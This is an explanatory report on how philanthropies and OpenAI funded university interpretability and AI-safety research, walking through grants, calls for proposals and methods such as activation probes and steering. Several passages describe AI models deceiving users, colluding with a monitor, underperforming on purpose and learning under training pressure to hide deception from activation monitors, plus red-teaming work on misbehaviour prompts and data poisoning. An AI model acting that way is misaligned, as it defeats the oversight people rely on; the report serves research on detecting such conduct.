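|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $14,459,002 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Grosse, Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang |
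| Updated March 2024 | $15,700,072 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Ganguli, Grosse |
| Updated May 2025 | $16,604,737 | Bau, Belilovsky, Fong, Ganguli, Grosse, Belinkov |

The first version listed MacDiarmid and Wang without an institution. Later versions omit them, along with two other people without an institution who were listed under other research directions. Everyone on the current list has a university or research institute beside their name, which makes the programme look more academic than it did in 2022. The funders give no reason for the changes.

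Six of the 24 recipients on the current list are interpretability researchers. Their share of the money is unknown because the total is not broken down by recipient. An equal division would give each recipient about $690,000 and the six together about $4.2 million, but the actual grants may have differed widely in size.

### Bau's laboratory at Northeastern

Open Philanthropy told applicants that it would not renew grants made under the 2021 call, but might invite those who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer ones. Bau received three further grants:

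- In November 2022, seven months after the first award, Open Philanthropy recommended $562,128 over two years for his research on interpreting large language models.
- In September 2023 it recommended $116,072 for a postdoctoral position in which Sam Marks would study mechanistic interpretability, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Good Ventures lists the same amount.
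- In May 2024, the month of the NSF award, Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,095,017 over two years. The stated purpose was the same as in November 2022.

These three grants total about $1.77 million, or a fifth of what NSF announced for NDIF. Funding rose from about $281,000 a year under the first research grant to about $548,000 a year under the second. The later grant was larger, as the 2021 call had suggested it might be, but it did not run longer.

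The stated purposes left Bau considerable freedom. "Interpreting large language models" covers almost everything his laboratory does, and neither research grant required him to answer a specific safety question. The grant for Marks was narrower because it paid for one named person.

The paper on NNsight and NDIF acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support for Bau and five of his co-authors. Although the grants were for research, they also contributed to infrastructure by paying some of the people who designed it. The acknowledgement doesn't show how much of their time each funder paid for, or whether they would have built the tools without Open Philanthropy.

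The published descriptions of Open Philanthropy's grants to Bau's group don't show that the grants helped it win the NSF award, and they mention neither NSF nor NDIF. The timing makes some influence possible. By the time NSF made its decision, Open Philanthropy had paid for up to two years of research in the laboratory, and reviewers generally want evidence that a group can do what it proposes. The grant of May 2024 can't have contributed much, since NSF would have reviewed the proposal before that month. It is equally possible that both funders independently recognized the same strong group. A statement from the reviewers would be better evidence, as would the NSF proposal itself if it relied on results or software that Open Philanthropy had funded.

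### Harvard, Stanford and Atticus Geiger's group

Open Philanthropy gave other groups similar amounts, but was more specific about what it wanted from some of them than from others.

The most specific grant was $1 million over two years to Harvard University. Longterm Wiki's *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* dates it to January 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant for research led by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas on how far language models have developed internal models of the user and of themselves as distinct agents.

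An experiment on this question might start with conversations in which some users write like beginners and others like experts. A researcher would record the activations and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier works, the activations contain information about the user's expertise, but the model might not use it. To test this, the researcher would change the activations so that the classifier labels a beginner as an expert, and check whether the model's answer becomes more technical. If it does, the model probably relies on that information in its replies.

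Studying a model's representation of itself is harder. A researcher can compare a guess about the user with facts about that user, but researchers have no agreed facts about what a model's self-representation should contain. A network may also have learned to describe AI assistants in general from its training text. The researcher would need to rule out that simpler explanation to show that the network represents itself as a distinct agent.

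The Harvard group also received $110,000 from the Longtermism Fund, a pooled fund for donors who want to reduce catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University* describes that grant in more detail than Open Philanthropy does its much larger one. Most of the money was meant to pay for a computing cluster and for graduate students or possibly postdocs. The group wanted to identify models of the world inside neural networks, such as a representation of the board in the game Othello, and to build tools for investigating networks.

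Its long-term goal was a dashboard that displays what an AI system believes about its user and about itself, which might help developers detect deception. Giving What We Can called the goal very ambitious and said its feasibility remained to be seen. It also cited OpenAI research that found reasonably clear explanations for only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) in GPT-2, an early language model.

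Before recommending the grant, Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, asked other researchers about the quality of the group's work and discussed with Wattenberg and Viégas how their plans might reduce catastrophic risk. This assessment took place before the research, so it isn't evidence that the grant worked.

The Harvard question resembles one that Olah singled out in 2021, which was to what extent a model represents the mental states, emotions and beliefs of the people in a dialogue. Open Philanthropy's interests were clearly close to the group's own. Wattenberg and Viégas already studied models of the world inside networks, so they may have used the money to do more of what they already wanted to do.

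Stanford University's funding had the least specific purpose. Good Ventures confirms a gift of $743,500 for AI interpretability research led by Christopher Potts, a professor of linguistics, but doesn't specify a narrower research question. Potts's group could therefore change direction if a method turned out badly, but the funder has little basis for objecting if the research moves away from safety.

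Atticus Geiger heads the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, for which Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years. Besides the group's own research, the grant was meant to pay for mentoring and for open-source teaching materials about mechanistic interpretability. Course materials can help students at universities without a specialist in the field, which is also an aim of NDIF's training programme. The award does not separate teaching costs from research costs, so the full $737,000 overstates the spending on research.

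The public records of these grants describe what the funders intended to support but do not name any resulting papers. Grantees under the 2021 call had to report their progress to Open Philanthropy rather than to the public. Outsiders therefore have to trace results through the acknowledgements in papers, which works reasonably well for a project with one main funder but badly for a laboratory that draws on several grants at once.

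### Regranting through FAR.AI

Open Philanthropy also funded university researchers through FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research organization founded in 2022. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, Open Philanthropy gave it $12 million for grants to academics and independent researchers.

An expert with a strong track record had to nominate each researcher, and FAR.AI then decided whom to fund. FAR.AI attributed this restriction to its limited capacity to evaluate proposals and said it planned to launch public calls for proposals soon. Nomination saves time because somebody knowledgeable has already vouched for each candidate. But it excludes capable researchers whom none of the nominators knows, which probably favours universities that already have links to the AI safety field.

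FAR.AI lists four grants without their amounts. The grant closest to interpretability went to Nicholas Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley, to help explain the decisions of AI systems that outperform humans. He planned to use weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and to focus on domains such as chess and Go, where superhuman systems already exist. It is unclear from the description whether the project would examine activations, since a model could also produce explanations from the positions and moves alone.

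The other three projects concern robustness and security:

- Wenbo Guo at the University of California, Santa Barbara, planned automated tests that search for prompts that make a model misbehave.
- Ashwinee Panda at the University of Maryland wanted to make safety training harder to undo.
- Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich proposed to study several kinds of attack, including the poisoning of training data.

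The $12 million is more than NSF announced for NDIF, but it should not be counted as interpretability funding. At most one project in four on the published list is interpretability research, and it may not be mechanistic.

FAR.AI has since raised more money for its own work. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments made in 2025 by Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others. FAR.AI planned to use the money to expand its research team from 15 people to more than 30, set up a technical governance division, train at least 20 fellows a year, and hold more events. The plans it announced do not include grants to university laboratories.

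### New university grants in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy issued another call in 2025 and expected to spend roughly $40 million on it, according to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Two university grants from this period relate more closely to the behaviour of current models than Bau's did.

In June 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $499,597 over three years for Emma Pierson at the University of California, Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior* describes how the project would adapt a method from her earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. That research analysed collections of text, including restaurant reviews from Yelp, in three steps:

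1. A sparse autoencoder identified features of the text.
2. The researchers selected features that predicted an outcome, such as the number of stars a customer gave.
3. A language model described each of those features in plain English as a hypothesis that people could test, for example that words associated with quick service lead to higher scores.

The new study uses prompts instead of reviews, and the outcome is whether an AI system gives a harmful response. The method might find, for example, that harmful responses are more common when a prompt describes the request as fiction. To show that the fictional framing causes them, researchers would have to add or remove it while leaving the rest of the request unchanged. Otherwise, the difference might arise because people who write fictional prompts ask for more dangerous things.

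The grant also allows Pierson to try newer versions of the tool, including Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and fine features together in nested sets, and transcoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input.

This project uses a sparse autoencoder but doesn't necessarily look inside the system under study. The method needs prompts and a record of which ones led to harm, and researchers can collect both through a commercial API. They could therefore study closed frontier models, which they can't do with Bau's tools unless a company grants access. The explanation is shallower, however, because the method can identify what in a prompt triggers a harmful answer but not the circuit that produces it.

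Sarah Wiegreffe at the University of Maryland received $270,000 from Coefficient Giving for a project announced in April 2026. Many advanced models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble. Wiegreffe will test whether this reasoning will remain transparent or whether future models might learn to skip the step that generates explanations, according to the university's *Sarah Wiegreffe Receives Grant to Stress-Test the Future of AI Transparency* (2026).

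Anyone who receives a model's written reasoning can read it, but it is harder to establish whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. A researcher might delete or alter a step and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed that step, or it may have reached the same answer another way. Evidence from activations could help distinguish these cases.

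Olah's 2021 requirements would probably have excluded Pierson's project, because it does not translate a network's parameters into an algorithm. By the time it funded Pierson, Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for interpretability tools that answered a practical safety question without promising a full explanation of the model. Two grants are too few to establish a general shift, and Open Philanthropy continued to fund broader research on model internals after the first awards, including $1,095,017 for Bau in 2024.

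## What Open Philanthropy's 2025 call asked of interpretability researchers

Open Philanthropy described what it had come to want from interpretability research much more explicitly in its February 2025 call for proposals than in its grants to Pierson and Wiegreffe. It invited applications in 21 areas of technical AI safety. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, more than twice what it awarded after the 2021 call, and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough.

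### Terms and marks

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) required applicants to start with a 300-word expression of interest, whereas the 2021 call had required two to five pages. Open Philanthropy promised to reply within two weeks. Applicants who passed this stage submitted a research plan, a timeline and a budget, and could expect a decision about two months later. The deadline was 15 April, but the form stayed open until 15 July, mainly for people whom staff had asked to revise and resubmit.

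Open Philanthropy planned for most grants to be between $50,000 and $5 million. A small grant might only pay for API credits or cloud machines, while a large one could fund a new research organization. University researchers could request salaries and expenses for a project of six months to two years. New professors and people seeking faculty jobs could also request a start-up package for their laboratory, which is probably a better way to pay for engineers and equipment than a project grant.

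Open Philanthropy told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its worries about AI. It worried that AI agents of roughly human ability might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers, and that today's safety techniques might fail on systems far more capable than people. Developers of these more capable systems would need to predict how the systems would act in new situations, and Open Philanthropy hoped that more transparent models could help.

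Open Philanthropy starred eight of the call's 21 areas as topics it was especially eager to fund. It marked three others with a dagger to indicate a high bar, and advised applicants to avoid those areas if they had a choice. The remaining ten had no mark.

The interpretability group, called "model transparency", has seven areas, more than any other group, but only one star, while four of the five areas on adversarial testing have stars. Open Philanthropy cautioned that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and was not an objective ranking. Some applicants may not have seen the full ranking, since the short announcement that Open Philanthropy (2025) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum left out the model transparency group's only star and all three daggers.

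### Interpretability against a good prompt

The starred area in the group is applying white-box techniques to practical tasks, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave, removing dangerous knowledge, and drawing out a model's full abilities in a test when it might be underperforming on purpose.

Another of the tasks is steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. With an SAE, a researcher picks a feature, takes the matching column d of the matrix W_dec, and adds a multiple of it to the activations:

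x′ = x + αd.

The number α sets the strength of the push. The obvious alternative is an instruction in the prompt, which requires no SAE and also works on closed models.

Steering with SAE features has not clearly beaten prompt engineering. Open Philanthropy's (2025) detailed guide to the call cites an experiment in which Durmus and colleagues steered a model with SAE features to reduce bias and did no better than with prompting.

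The guide's other main example is a model that gives a dangerous answer to, say, one prompt in a billion. Testing it on random prompts would take billions of attempts, so Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate the rate with fewer. Importance sampling tests riskier prompts more often and corrects the estimate to account for this. Activation extrapolation fits a statistical model to the activations and calculates how often they would produce the dangerous answer. Importance sampling, which the guide classes as a black-box method, gave better results.

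Because of these comparisons, Open Philanthropy set one firm condition for the area, which was that projects had to compare the strongest available white-box and black-box methods for their task. It wanted researchers to fix the objective, and the data and model access allowed to every method, in advance. They would then test whether any white-box method, or a mixture of both kinds, beats the best black-box one. Where appropriate, the comparison should include fine-tuning (training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour).

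Open Philanthropy expected current white-box techniques to fail at many of the tasks, because their explanations do not match the model's real computation closely enough. It welcomed research into why they fail, so a group could propose a careful study that was likely to produce a negative result.

The condition is sensible because, without it, a group could spend a year building a steering method that does no more than one sentence in the prompt would have done. A possible objection is that prompting works best on models that follow instructions, while safety researchers worry most about models that don't. Open Philanthropy partly anticipated this objection by asking for cases in which prompting and fine-tuning fail but steering might succeed, and it suggested looking at models that keep concealing information when asked about it directly. It also wanted tests of whether steering generalizes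 better than prompting or fine-tuning from a small set of examples.

The evidence against white-box methods also covers only two tasks, reducing bias and estimating rare events. A method that does worse at both could still be useful for another. These results justify requiring a comparison, but not predicting its outcome.

### Catching lies in the activations

Activation monitoring, an area without a mark, uses activations to catch bad behaviour as it happens. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. A simple probe computes

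p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the list of activations. Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 when the model is about to state something false, for example, and close to 0 otherwise. Once the model is in use, the system raises an alarm whenever p passes a chosen threshold.

Olah's requirements of 2021 had excluded classifiers like this. Four years later such classifiers had an area of their own.

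The alternative is to have a second AI model read the first one's outputs. Open Philanthropy worried that the second model might be weaker than the first, miss subtle flaws in its work, or collude with it. Researchers had already built probes that detect false statements, code that tampers with its own tests, and answers to prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. But Open Philanthropy knew of no case where probes had been useful for realistic oversight.

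Applicants had to compare their probes with strong baselines. The natural baseline was the monitored model itself, fine-tuned as a classifier, or, if labelled data was scarce, perhaps a model prompted to act as one. A probe that does worse than the baseline can still be useful if it catches lies the baseline misses. Suppose the baseline catches 80 lies out of 100 and the probe catches 60, including 15 that the baseline missed. Together they catch 95, although the combination may also raise more false alarms.

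Open Philanthropy preferred probes that classify what a model is about to write over those that classify the text it has received. It was especially interested in detecting falsehoods, because an accurate lie detector would also expose many other kinds of bad behaviour.

Open Philanthropy also wanted probes to work in situations unlike those in their training data. One project it suggested was to collect several sets of examples of lying, such as models standing by a false statement or playing games of deception. Researchers would train a probe on a few of the sets and test it on the rest. A probe that had learned only the games' vocabulary would fail the test.

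### Looking beyond sparse autoencoders

Finding feature representations, also unmarked, was the area closest to SAE research. Open Philanthropy called sparse dictionary learning with SAEs a significant breakthrough but listed several problems with it. The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct seems to matter for the model's performance, and better SAEs have not solved the problem. It is also often unclear whether a learned feature has a single meaning, or whether it is a basic unit of the model's computation.

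Every applicant in this area had to say which blind spot or limitation of sparse dictionary learning their project would address. The guide suggests questioning two assumptions in particular.

- **Features are linear.** On this view each feature corresponds to one direction in the activations, and more of the feature means a larger number in that direction. A model could do something else. It might arrange the days of the week around a circle, for instance, in which case the position on the circle carries the meaning. Open Philanthropy considered the evidence for non-linear features weak for language models and strong for some other kinds of network.
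- **Features are sparse.** The SAE's penalty rewards it for keeping most features at zero, but some properties may be present all the time. The penalty also seems to favour very narrow features over general ones, so an SAE might learn a separate feature for each breed of dog and none for dogs.

Some researchers make a more radical proposal, which is to decompose a model's weights instead of its activations. They argue that nobody can find the model's true features by studying activations one point at a time. Open Philanthropy was also open to this approach.

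Open Philanthropy discouraged "hill-climbing", or small changes to an existing technique that raise its score on an established metric. Well-motivated modifications of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could qualify, but other things being equal, it preferred proposals that departed further from existing methods. Many researchers were already improving SAEs, and it did not want the field to concentrate on a narrow range of research. Google DeepMind deprioritized SAE research the same year.

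A powerful probe can work out a property from a model's activations even if the model never computed that property. Open Philanthropy also favoured proposals that guard against this, though it did not require them to. Its guide suggests training the same probe again on randomly assigned labels, and once more on activations from a suitably randomized model. If, for example, the probe is right 92% of the time on the real model's activations and 88% of the time on the randomized model's, most of its accuracy comes from the probe or the text, and is weak evidence of what the real model has learned.

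### Toy models, benchmarks and new architectures

A toy model is a simplified network that reproduces one aspect of a large language model. Toy models are usually very small, so a university group can often study one without a cluster or an engineer. They also let researchers control the network's training data.

Toy models help with a dispute about prompts that contain worked examples. Some researchers think a model learns a new task from the examples, while others think it only recognizes a task it already knows. Researchers can't easily check everything a commercial model was trained on, but they choose a toy model's training data, so they know which tasks are new to it.

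Open Philanthropy required such proposals to name an unexplained phenomenon in language models and say why it matters. The research should also eventually return to real language models. Alternatively, a group could explain the whole computation of a small network, if researchers were likely to learn something new from it. Nanda and colleagues had done this for one network, which became a popular test case for other methods. Open Philanthropy worried that researchers would fit their methods too closely to that example, and wanted a wider range of fully explained networks.

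Benchmarks raise a related problem because interpretability researchers disagree about what counts as evidence that an explanation is right. One approach is to build networks that carry out a known algorithm and test whether a method can recover it. According to the guide, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues puts each step of the algorithm in a separate component of the network, so it doesn't test whether a method can separate several computations inside one component, which is much of what SAEs are for. Open Philanthropy preferred benchmarks that leave more of the structure to training, so that the test networks resemble real ones.

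The group also includes "externalizing reasoning", which is closer to model design than to interpretability. The aim is a small language model that can do very little in a single pass but much more when it writes out its reasoning in ordinary language that people can read. Proposals had to take this further than companies already had commercial reasons to.

"More transparent architectures" was the only area in the group marked with a dagger. It covered designing language models to be easier to understand from the start. One idea was to replace some of a model's layers with plain-language questions about the text, which another model would answer. As first imagined, this would take too much compute, because each pass through the network would need many calls to the second model.

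Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for its doubt. It thought the subject had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and it admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. The second reason means that a good idea could have failed because no evaluator recognized it.

Applicants in this area had to plan to build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a small research model with about 70 million parameters, and show that it was easier to interpret than existing models. Describing a component in plain English did not count as proof because, as the guide points out, matrix multiplication can also be described in English, and that does not make a network easier to understand.

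### One proposal, three areas

As a hypothetical example of these conditions, a university group might propose a new SAE for Llama-3.1-8B. With 50 features active per token, the best existing SAE fails to reconstruct 20% of the variation in the activations and the new one fails to reconstruct 19%, so its reconstruction error is 5% lower. Both SAEs need to have the same number of active features, because anyone can lower the error by weakening the penalty λ so that more features activate.

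This is a real improvement, and a machine learning conference might accept a paper on it. But as it stands, it fits poorly in all three areas where the group might apply.

**Finding feature representations.** The proposal makes a small change to raise a standard score and doesn't identify a blind spot of sparse dictionary learning. The group could answer that reconstruction error is on Open Philanthropy's list of problems. But a feature that accounts for 0.1% of the variation could lie entirely within the 19% still not reconstructed, and might be the one that matters for safety.

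A stronger version of the project would start from a hypothesis about what the SAE misses. Every sentence is formal or informal to some degree, so formality may be a feature that is always active, and the sparsity penalty may lead the SAE to handle it badly.

1. Train a probe to read formality from the original activations, and check whether the same information survives in the SAE's reconstruction.
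2. Repeat the probe with random labels and on a randomized model, to make sure that the real model represents formality.
3. Add a part to the SAE that has no sparsity penalty, and see whether it picks up the missing information.
4. Change that part's value and check whether the model's writing becomes more or less formal.
5. Score the new SAE on SAEBench, the standard set of tests that the guide recommends.

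**Applications of white-box techniques.** Here the original proposal lacks a task and a black-box baseline. The group could try to stop Llama from refusing harmless requests without making it comply with harmful ones. The group would compare the new SAE with the old one, steering without an SAE, fine-tuning, and the best prompt it can write.

Suppose Llama refuses 300 of 1,000 harmless requests. The old SAE reduces this to 145, the new one to 140, and the prompt to 100, so the new SAE is better than the old one but worse than the prompt. If combining the new SAE with the prompt reduces refusals to 70, the group has found a practical use for the SAE. If not, the group can investigate why, which the call also encouraged.

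For activation monitoring, the guide suggests training probes on an SAE's features instead of on the raw activations. The group could build such a probe to detect false answers before Llama gives them. If it has 50,000 labelled answers, it should compare the probe with Llama fine-tuned on the same labels. If it has only 200, a prompted model may be the fairer comparison. It would also need to train a probe on the raw activations to tell whether the SAE had contributed anything. The new SAE's lower reconstruction error matters here only if the extra information it recovers is about truth.

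All these comparisons require GPU time and labelled data, which a small group may not have, so the call let applicants request money for cloud computing and to pay companies that produce human data.

### What came of the call

Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for AI safety funding. It also simplified its approval process for the call so that staff could decide faster. Only the broad results are public. Coefficient Giving credits the call with helping to raise its technical AI safety grants from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 total was spread over more than 200 grants, so the average was below $785,000.

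Those totals cover everything the technical team funded that year, including any grants made outside the call. The increase of $111 million is almost three times the $40 million planned for the call, so either the call far exceeded that budget or much of the new money was awarded outside the call. The totals do not show how many people applied or what share of the money went to universities.

Larger figures for 2025 cover more than technical research. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical safety, security and the training of new people for the field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), an outside digest, estimates $400 million for the funder's wider AI safety work and counts 226 grants for it on public lists.

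At least one university researcher, the computer scientist Huan Sun of Ohio State University, received money through the call. Her university announced that she had won two grants for AI safety research in *TDAI Faculty Member, Huan Sun, Attracts Funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025). A copy of the engineering college's notice on the grant-search site Granted AI attributes both grants to the 2025 call. The notice describes the work as research on the risk that AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them, which may or may not involve interpretability.

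Awards for interpretability are harder to trace to the call. Pierson's grant for research with SAEs dates from June 2025, when staff were still working through applications. Wiegreffe's project on written reasoning resembles one of the call's starred areas, on hidden meanings in such reasoning. Both links are circumstantial, and Wiegreffe's university announced her grant a year after the deadline.

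The guide may also have influenced people who never applied. It contains about a hundred example projects and links to hundreds of papers. Open Philanthropy shared it on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, and asked readers to comment on its priorities. It described the guide as an "opinionated overview" for technical people entering the field.

Coefficient Giving's calls in 2026 had other subjects:

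- A *Request for Proposals* on AI governance had a deadline of 25 January.
- Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed on 7 February. Later that month, the funder announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned.
- A call on AI and global health offered $10–30 million until 21 August, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).
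- Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* looks for founders who will start ambitious AI safety initiatives. An interpretability researcher could apply, but would have to want to run an organization.

Project Tailwind is part of a broader move towards large grants. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. It approved $160 million, four times the planned budget of the entire 2025 call, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It also said staff time was the main limit on its work. If a grant to a professor takes nearly as much staff time as a much larger grant to an institute, that limit puts university laboratories at a disadvantage.

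Another technical call may still follow, because the technical team was recruiting fellows whose possible tasks included writing a section of a future call. Two of the team's programme officers, Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau, list interpretability among their subjects, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the AI safety fellowship programme MATS.

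## OpenAI's Superalignment grants and Schmidt Sciences' call on deception

Open Philanthropy saw an accurate lie detector as one of many possible results of interpretability research. OpenAI had already offered universities money in December 2023 to look for one. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences limited an interpretability call for proposals to deceptive behaviour by language models.

### OpenAI's offer

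OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* was a $10 million programme, run in partnership with Eric Schmidt, for research on keeping AI systems safe once they are much smarter than people. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could request between $100,000 and $2 million. Projects could last one or two years, according to the University of Technology Sydney's notice *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying researchers to stop superintelligent AI from going rogue* dates the announcement to 14 December 2023 and the deadline to 18 February.

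OpenAI ran the programme, but Schmidt Futures, one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic ventures, may have provided half or more of the money. That figure comes from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*.

Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Few ordinary doctoral stipends come with a comparable research budget. At $3 per GPU-hour, the $75,000 for research would buy 25,000 hours, enough to run almost three GPUs all year, or the sixteen GPUs needed for Llama 3.1 405B for about 65 days.

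OpenAI believed that superhuman AI could arrive within ten years and that its existing training methods might not be enough. Those methods relied on people to judge a model's outputs. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of complicated code, people could not reliably tell whether the code was safe to run.

OpenAI described three research directions: training strong models under weak supervision, using AI to help people check AI outputs, and interpretability. On interpretability, it asked how researchers could understand a model's internals, and whether they could use that understanding to build "an AI lie detector".

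Suppose the model generates a million lines of code and a claim that they contain no security holes. Reviewers can't check this claim by reading the code. But if the model has computed that the claim is false, its activations may contain that information, and a probe could detect it without anyone understanding the code.

The difficulty is in training the probe. Researchers need examples of true and false statements, so they have to train it on subjects where they know the answers and then trust it on subjects where they don't. If it flags the million lines, nobody can easily tell whether it is right.

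Researchers can study this in advance with problems that only experts can solve. They train the probe only on labels that beginners could provide, then ask experts to check its outputs on the harder problems. Success would be encouraging, though a superhuman model might still represent difficult material in ways that the probe misses.

OpenAI's announcement set no conditions on method like those Open Philanthropy had set in 2021. To attract newcomers, OpenAI required no experience in alignment and promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline.

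### Oxford's award and the end of the team

In November 2024, the University of Oxford's Department of Engineering Science announced that it had won one of the grants for mechanistic interpretability. *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) names Philip Torr, a professor of computer vision and machine learning, as principal investigator. The research agenda came from his doctoral student Constantin Venhoff, whom Torr would supervise with Christian Schroeder de Witt. Ani Calinescu of the computer science department also joined the team.

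Oxford reports an acceptance rate below 2%. At that rate, if OpenAI made 50 awards averaging $200,000, for example, it would have received more than 2,500 applications. The rate indicates demand but is a poor measure of quality, because a short form open to newcomers attracts many speculative applications.

The grant was meant to fund a doctoral student's own ideas, which makes it more like Open Philanthropy's broad support for Bau than a commission to build a lie detector. Oxford said only that the work would apply mechanistic interpretability to the internal reasoning of language models. Its announcement preceded the research and contains no findings. An Oxford doctorate usually takes three or four years, longer than any grant OpenAI offered under the programme.

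OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company. Both are listed as contributors to the grant announcement. Six months later, Oxford still said the grant would fund Venhoff's work, so at least this award continued after the team was dissolved.

The Oxford award is weaker evidence about the programme as a whole. If OpenAI kept to its timetable, it chose the recipients by mid-March, two months before it dissolved the Superalignment team. The award therefore suggests that OpenAI honoured an existing commitment, and is not evidence of a second round. OpenAI later helped fund the Alignment Project, an international grant programme that the UK's AI Security Institute set up and Schmidt Sciences had backed from the start.

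Losing the Superalignment team matters to grantees even if they still receive their money, because the people who had defined the questions and would have been most interested in the answers no longer work together. A foundation can also reorganize, but a company's research priorities tend to change with its products and staff.

### Schmidt Sciences' first 27 safety projects

Eric Schmidt also funded safety research through Schmidt Sciences, which in February 2025 announced the first 27 projects of a $10 million programme, an average of about $370,000 each. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) describes the aim as developing methods to test and evaluate language models so that they are less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused.

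Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists 27 project titles in what appears to be the 2025 group, and only one mentions mechanistic interpretability. That project concerns test set contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions appear in a model's training data, so that the model's score partly measures memory. A researcher might look for activations that differ between recalling an answer and working one out, which would help detect contamination when a company keeps its training data secret.

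A few other titles could involve model internals, including one on why an attack that works on one model often works on another. Most of the titles concern benchmarks, AI agents, or groups of agents that interact. A second group, with 20 titles, covers models that spend extra computation on reasoning before they answer. One project studies latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's activations instead of in written words. Since there is no text to read, white-box methods are an obvious way to check such reasoning.

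Grant sizes varied widely. According to Ohio State's *Event Recap* (2026), Huan Sun and two colleagues received $500,000 from Schmidt Sciences for AI safety research, while Sachin Kumar received $92,364 for work on the safety of models as they generate answers. Sun had also received funding through Open Philanthropy's 2025 call.

Shi Feng, who studies when and how models learn to mislead their human supervisors, also has support from both funders. George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026) reports $820,000 from Coefficient Giving and additional money from Schmidt Sciences. The two foundations were therefore already funding some of the same people and topics before Schmidt Sciences opened its interpretability call.

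### What counts as deception

Schmidt Sciences set a deadline of 26 May 2026 for the interpretability pilot. It offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects of one to three years and accepted applications from around the world. It said signs of meaningful progress might lead to a much larger investment.

Schmidt Sciences required projects to help detect deceptive behaviour in language models, steer models away from it, or put such methods to practical use. It defined behaviour as deceptive when a model's words or actions conflict with its own internal representation of the truth or of the best thing to do. This excludes ordinary mistakes, such as repeating a false belief learned from training text.

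Besides outright lies, the definition includes leaving out information that the model knows the user needs, claiming too much confidence, tampering with evidence, and agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. Misrepresenting its own abilities would also count.

Researchers who use this definition need a way to establish what the model represents as true. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when someone asks for the capital of Australia. Another user says it must be Sydney, and the model agrees. The first answer suggests that the model still represented Canberra as the capital when it agreed. But the user's insistence might have changed the model's internal estimate, in which case the second answer is closer to a mistake than a lie.

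A probe might distinguish these cases by showing whether "Canberra" remains the model's best answer internally while it writes "Sydney". The probe is then part of the evidence that the model lied, so researchers can't also use that lie as independent proof that the probe works. They need other evidence, such as a model they have trained to conceal a fact.

Schmidt Sciences was more optimistic about probes than Open Philanthropy had been in 2025, describing them as the best current method for detecting these behaviours. Open Philanthropy's doubts could still be justified, because a method can outperform others on research tests without having been shown to work in practice. Schmidt Sciences also acknowledged that nobody had built a universal detector.

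### How a method had to prove itself

Like Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences wanted comparisons with black-box methods, and it was looking for white-box tools that come out ahead.

A fair comparison between a probe and a black-box monitor has to control for false alarms. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, and researchers set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of the 9,900 honest answers, or 99. If the probe catches 80 of the deceptive answers and the monitor catches 65, the probe is better on this test. But more than half of the probe's alarms are still false, which could be too many for people to investigate.

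Schmidt Sciences wanted steering methods that change the intended behaviour without unwanted side effects and outperform prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. A method that stops a model from lying by making it refuse to answer would presumably fail. Schmidt Sciences also wanted realistic tests that use behaviour the model produces itself. A probe that easily recognizes false sentences written by researchers may still miss the model's own deceptive answers.

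One approach in the call is to reward a model during training when a monitor finds no deception. The model may learn to avoid detection rather than to be honest. If the monitor reads one direction in the activations, training could move the relevant information elsewhere, and the monitor would raise fewer alarms while the deception continued. Schmidt Sciences cited work it considered promising on making such training robust, but researchers would need a separate test not used in training to know whether the training had worked.

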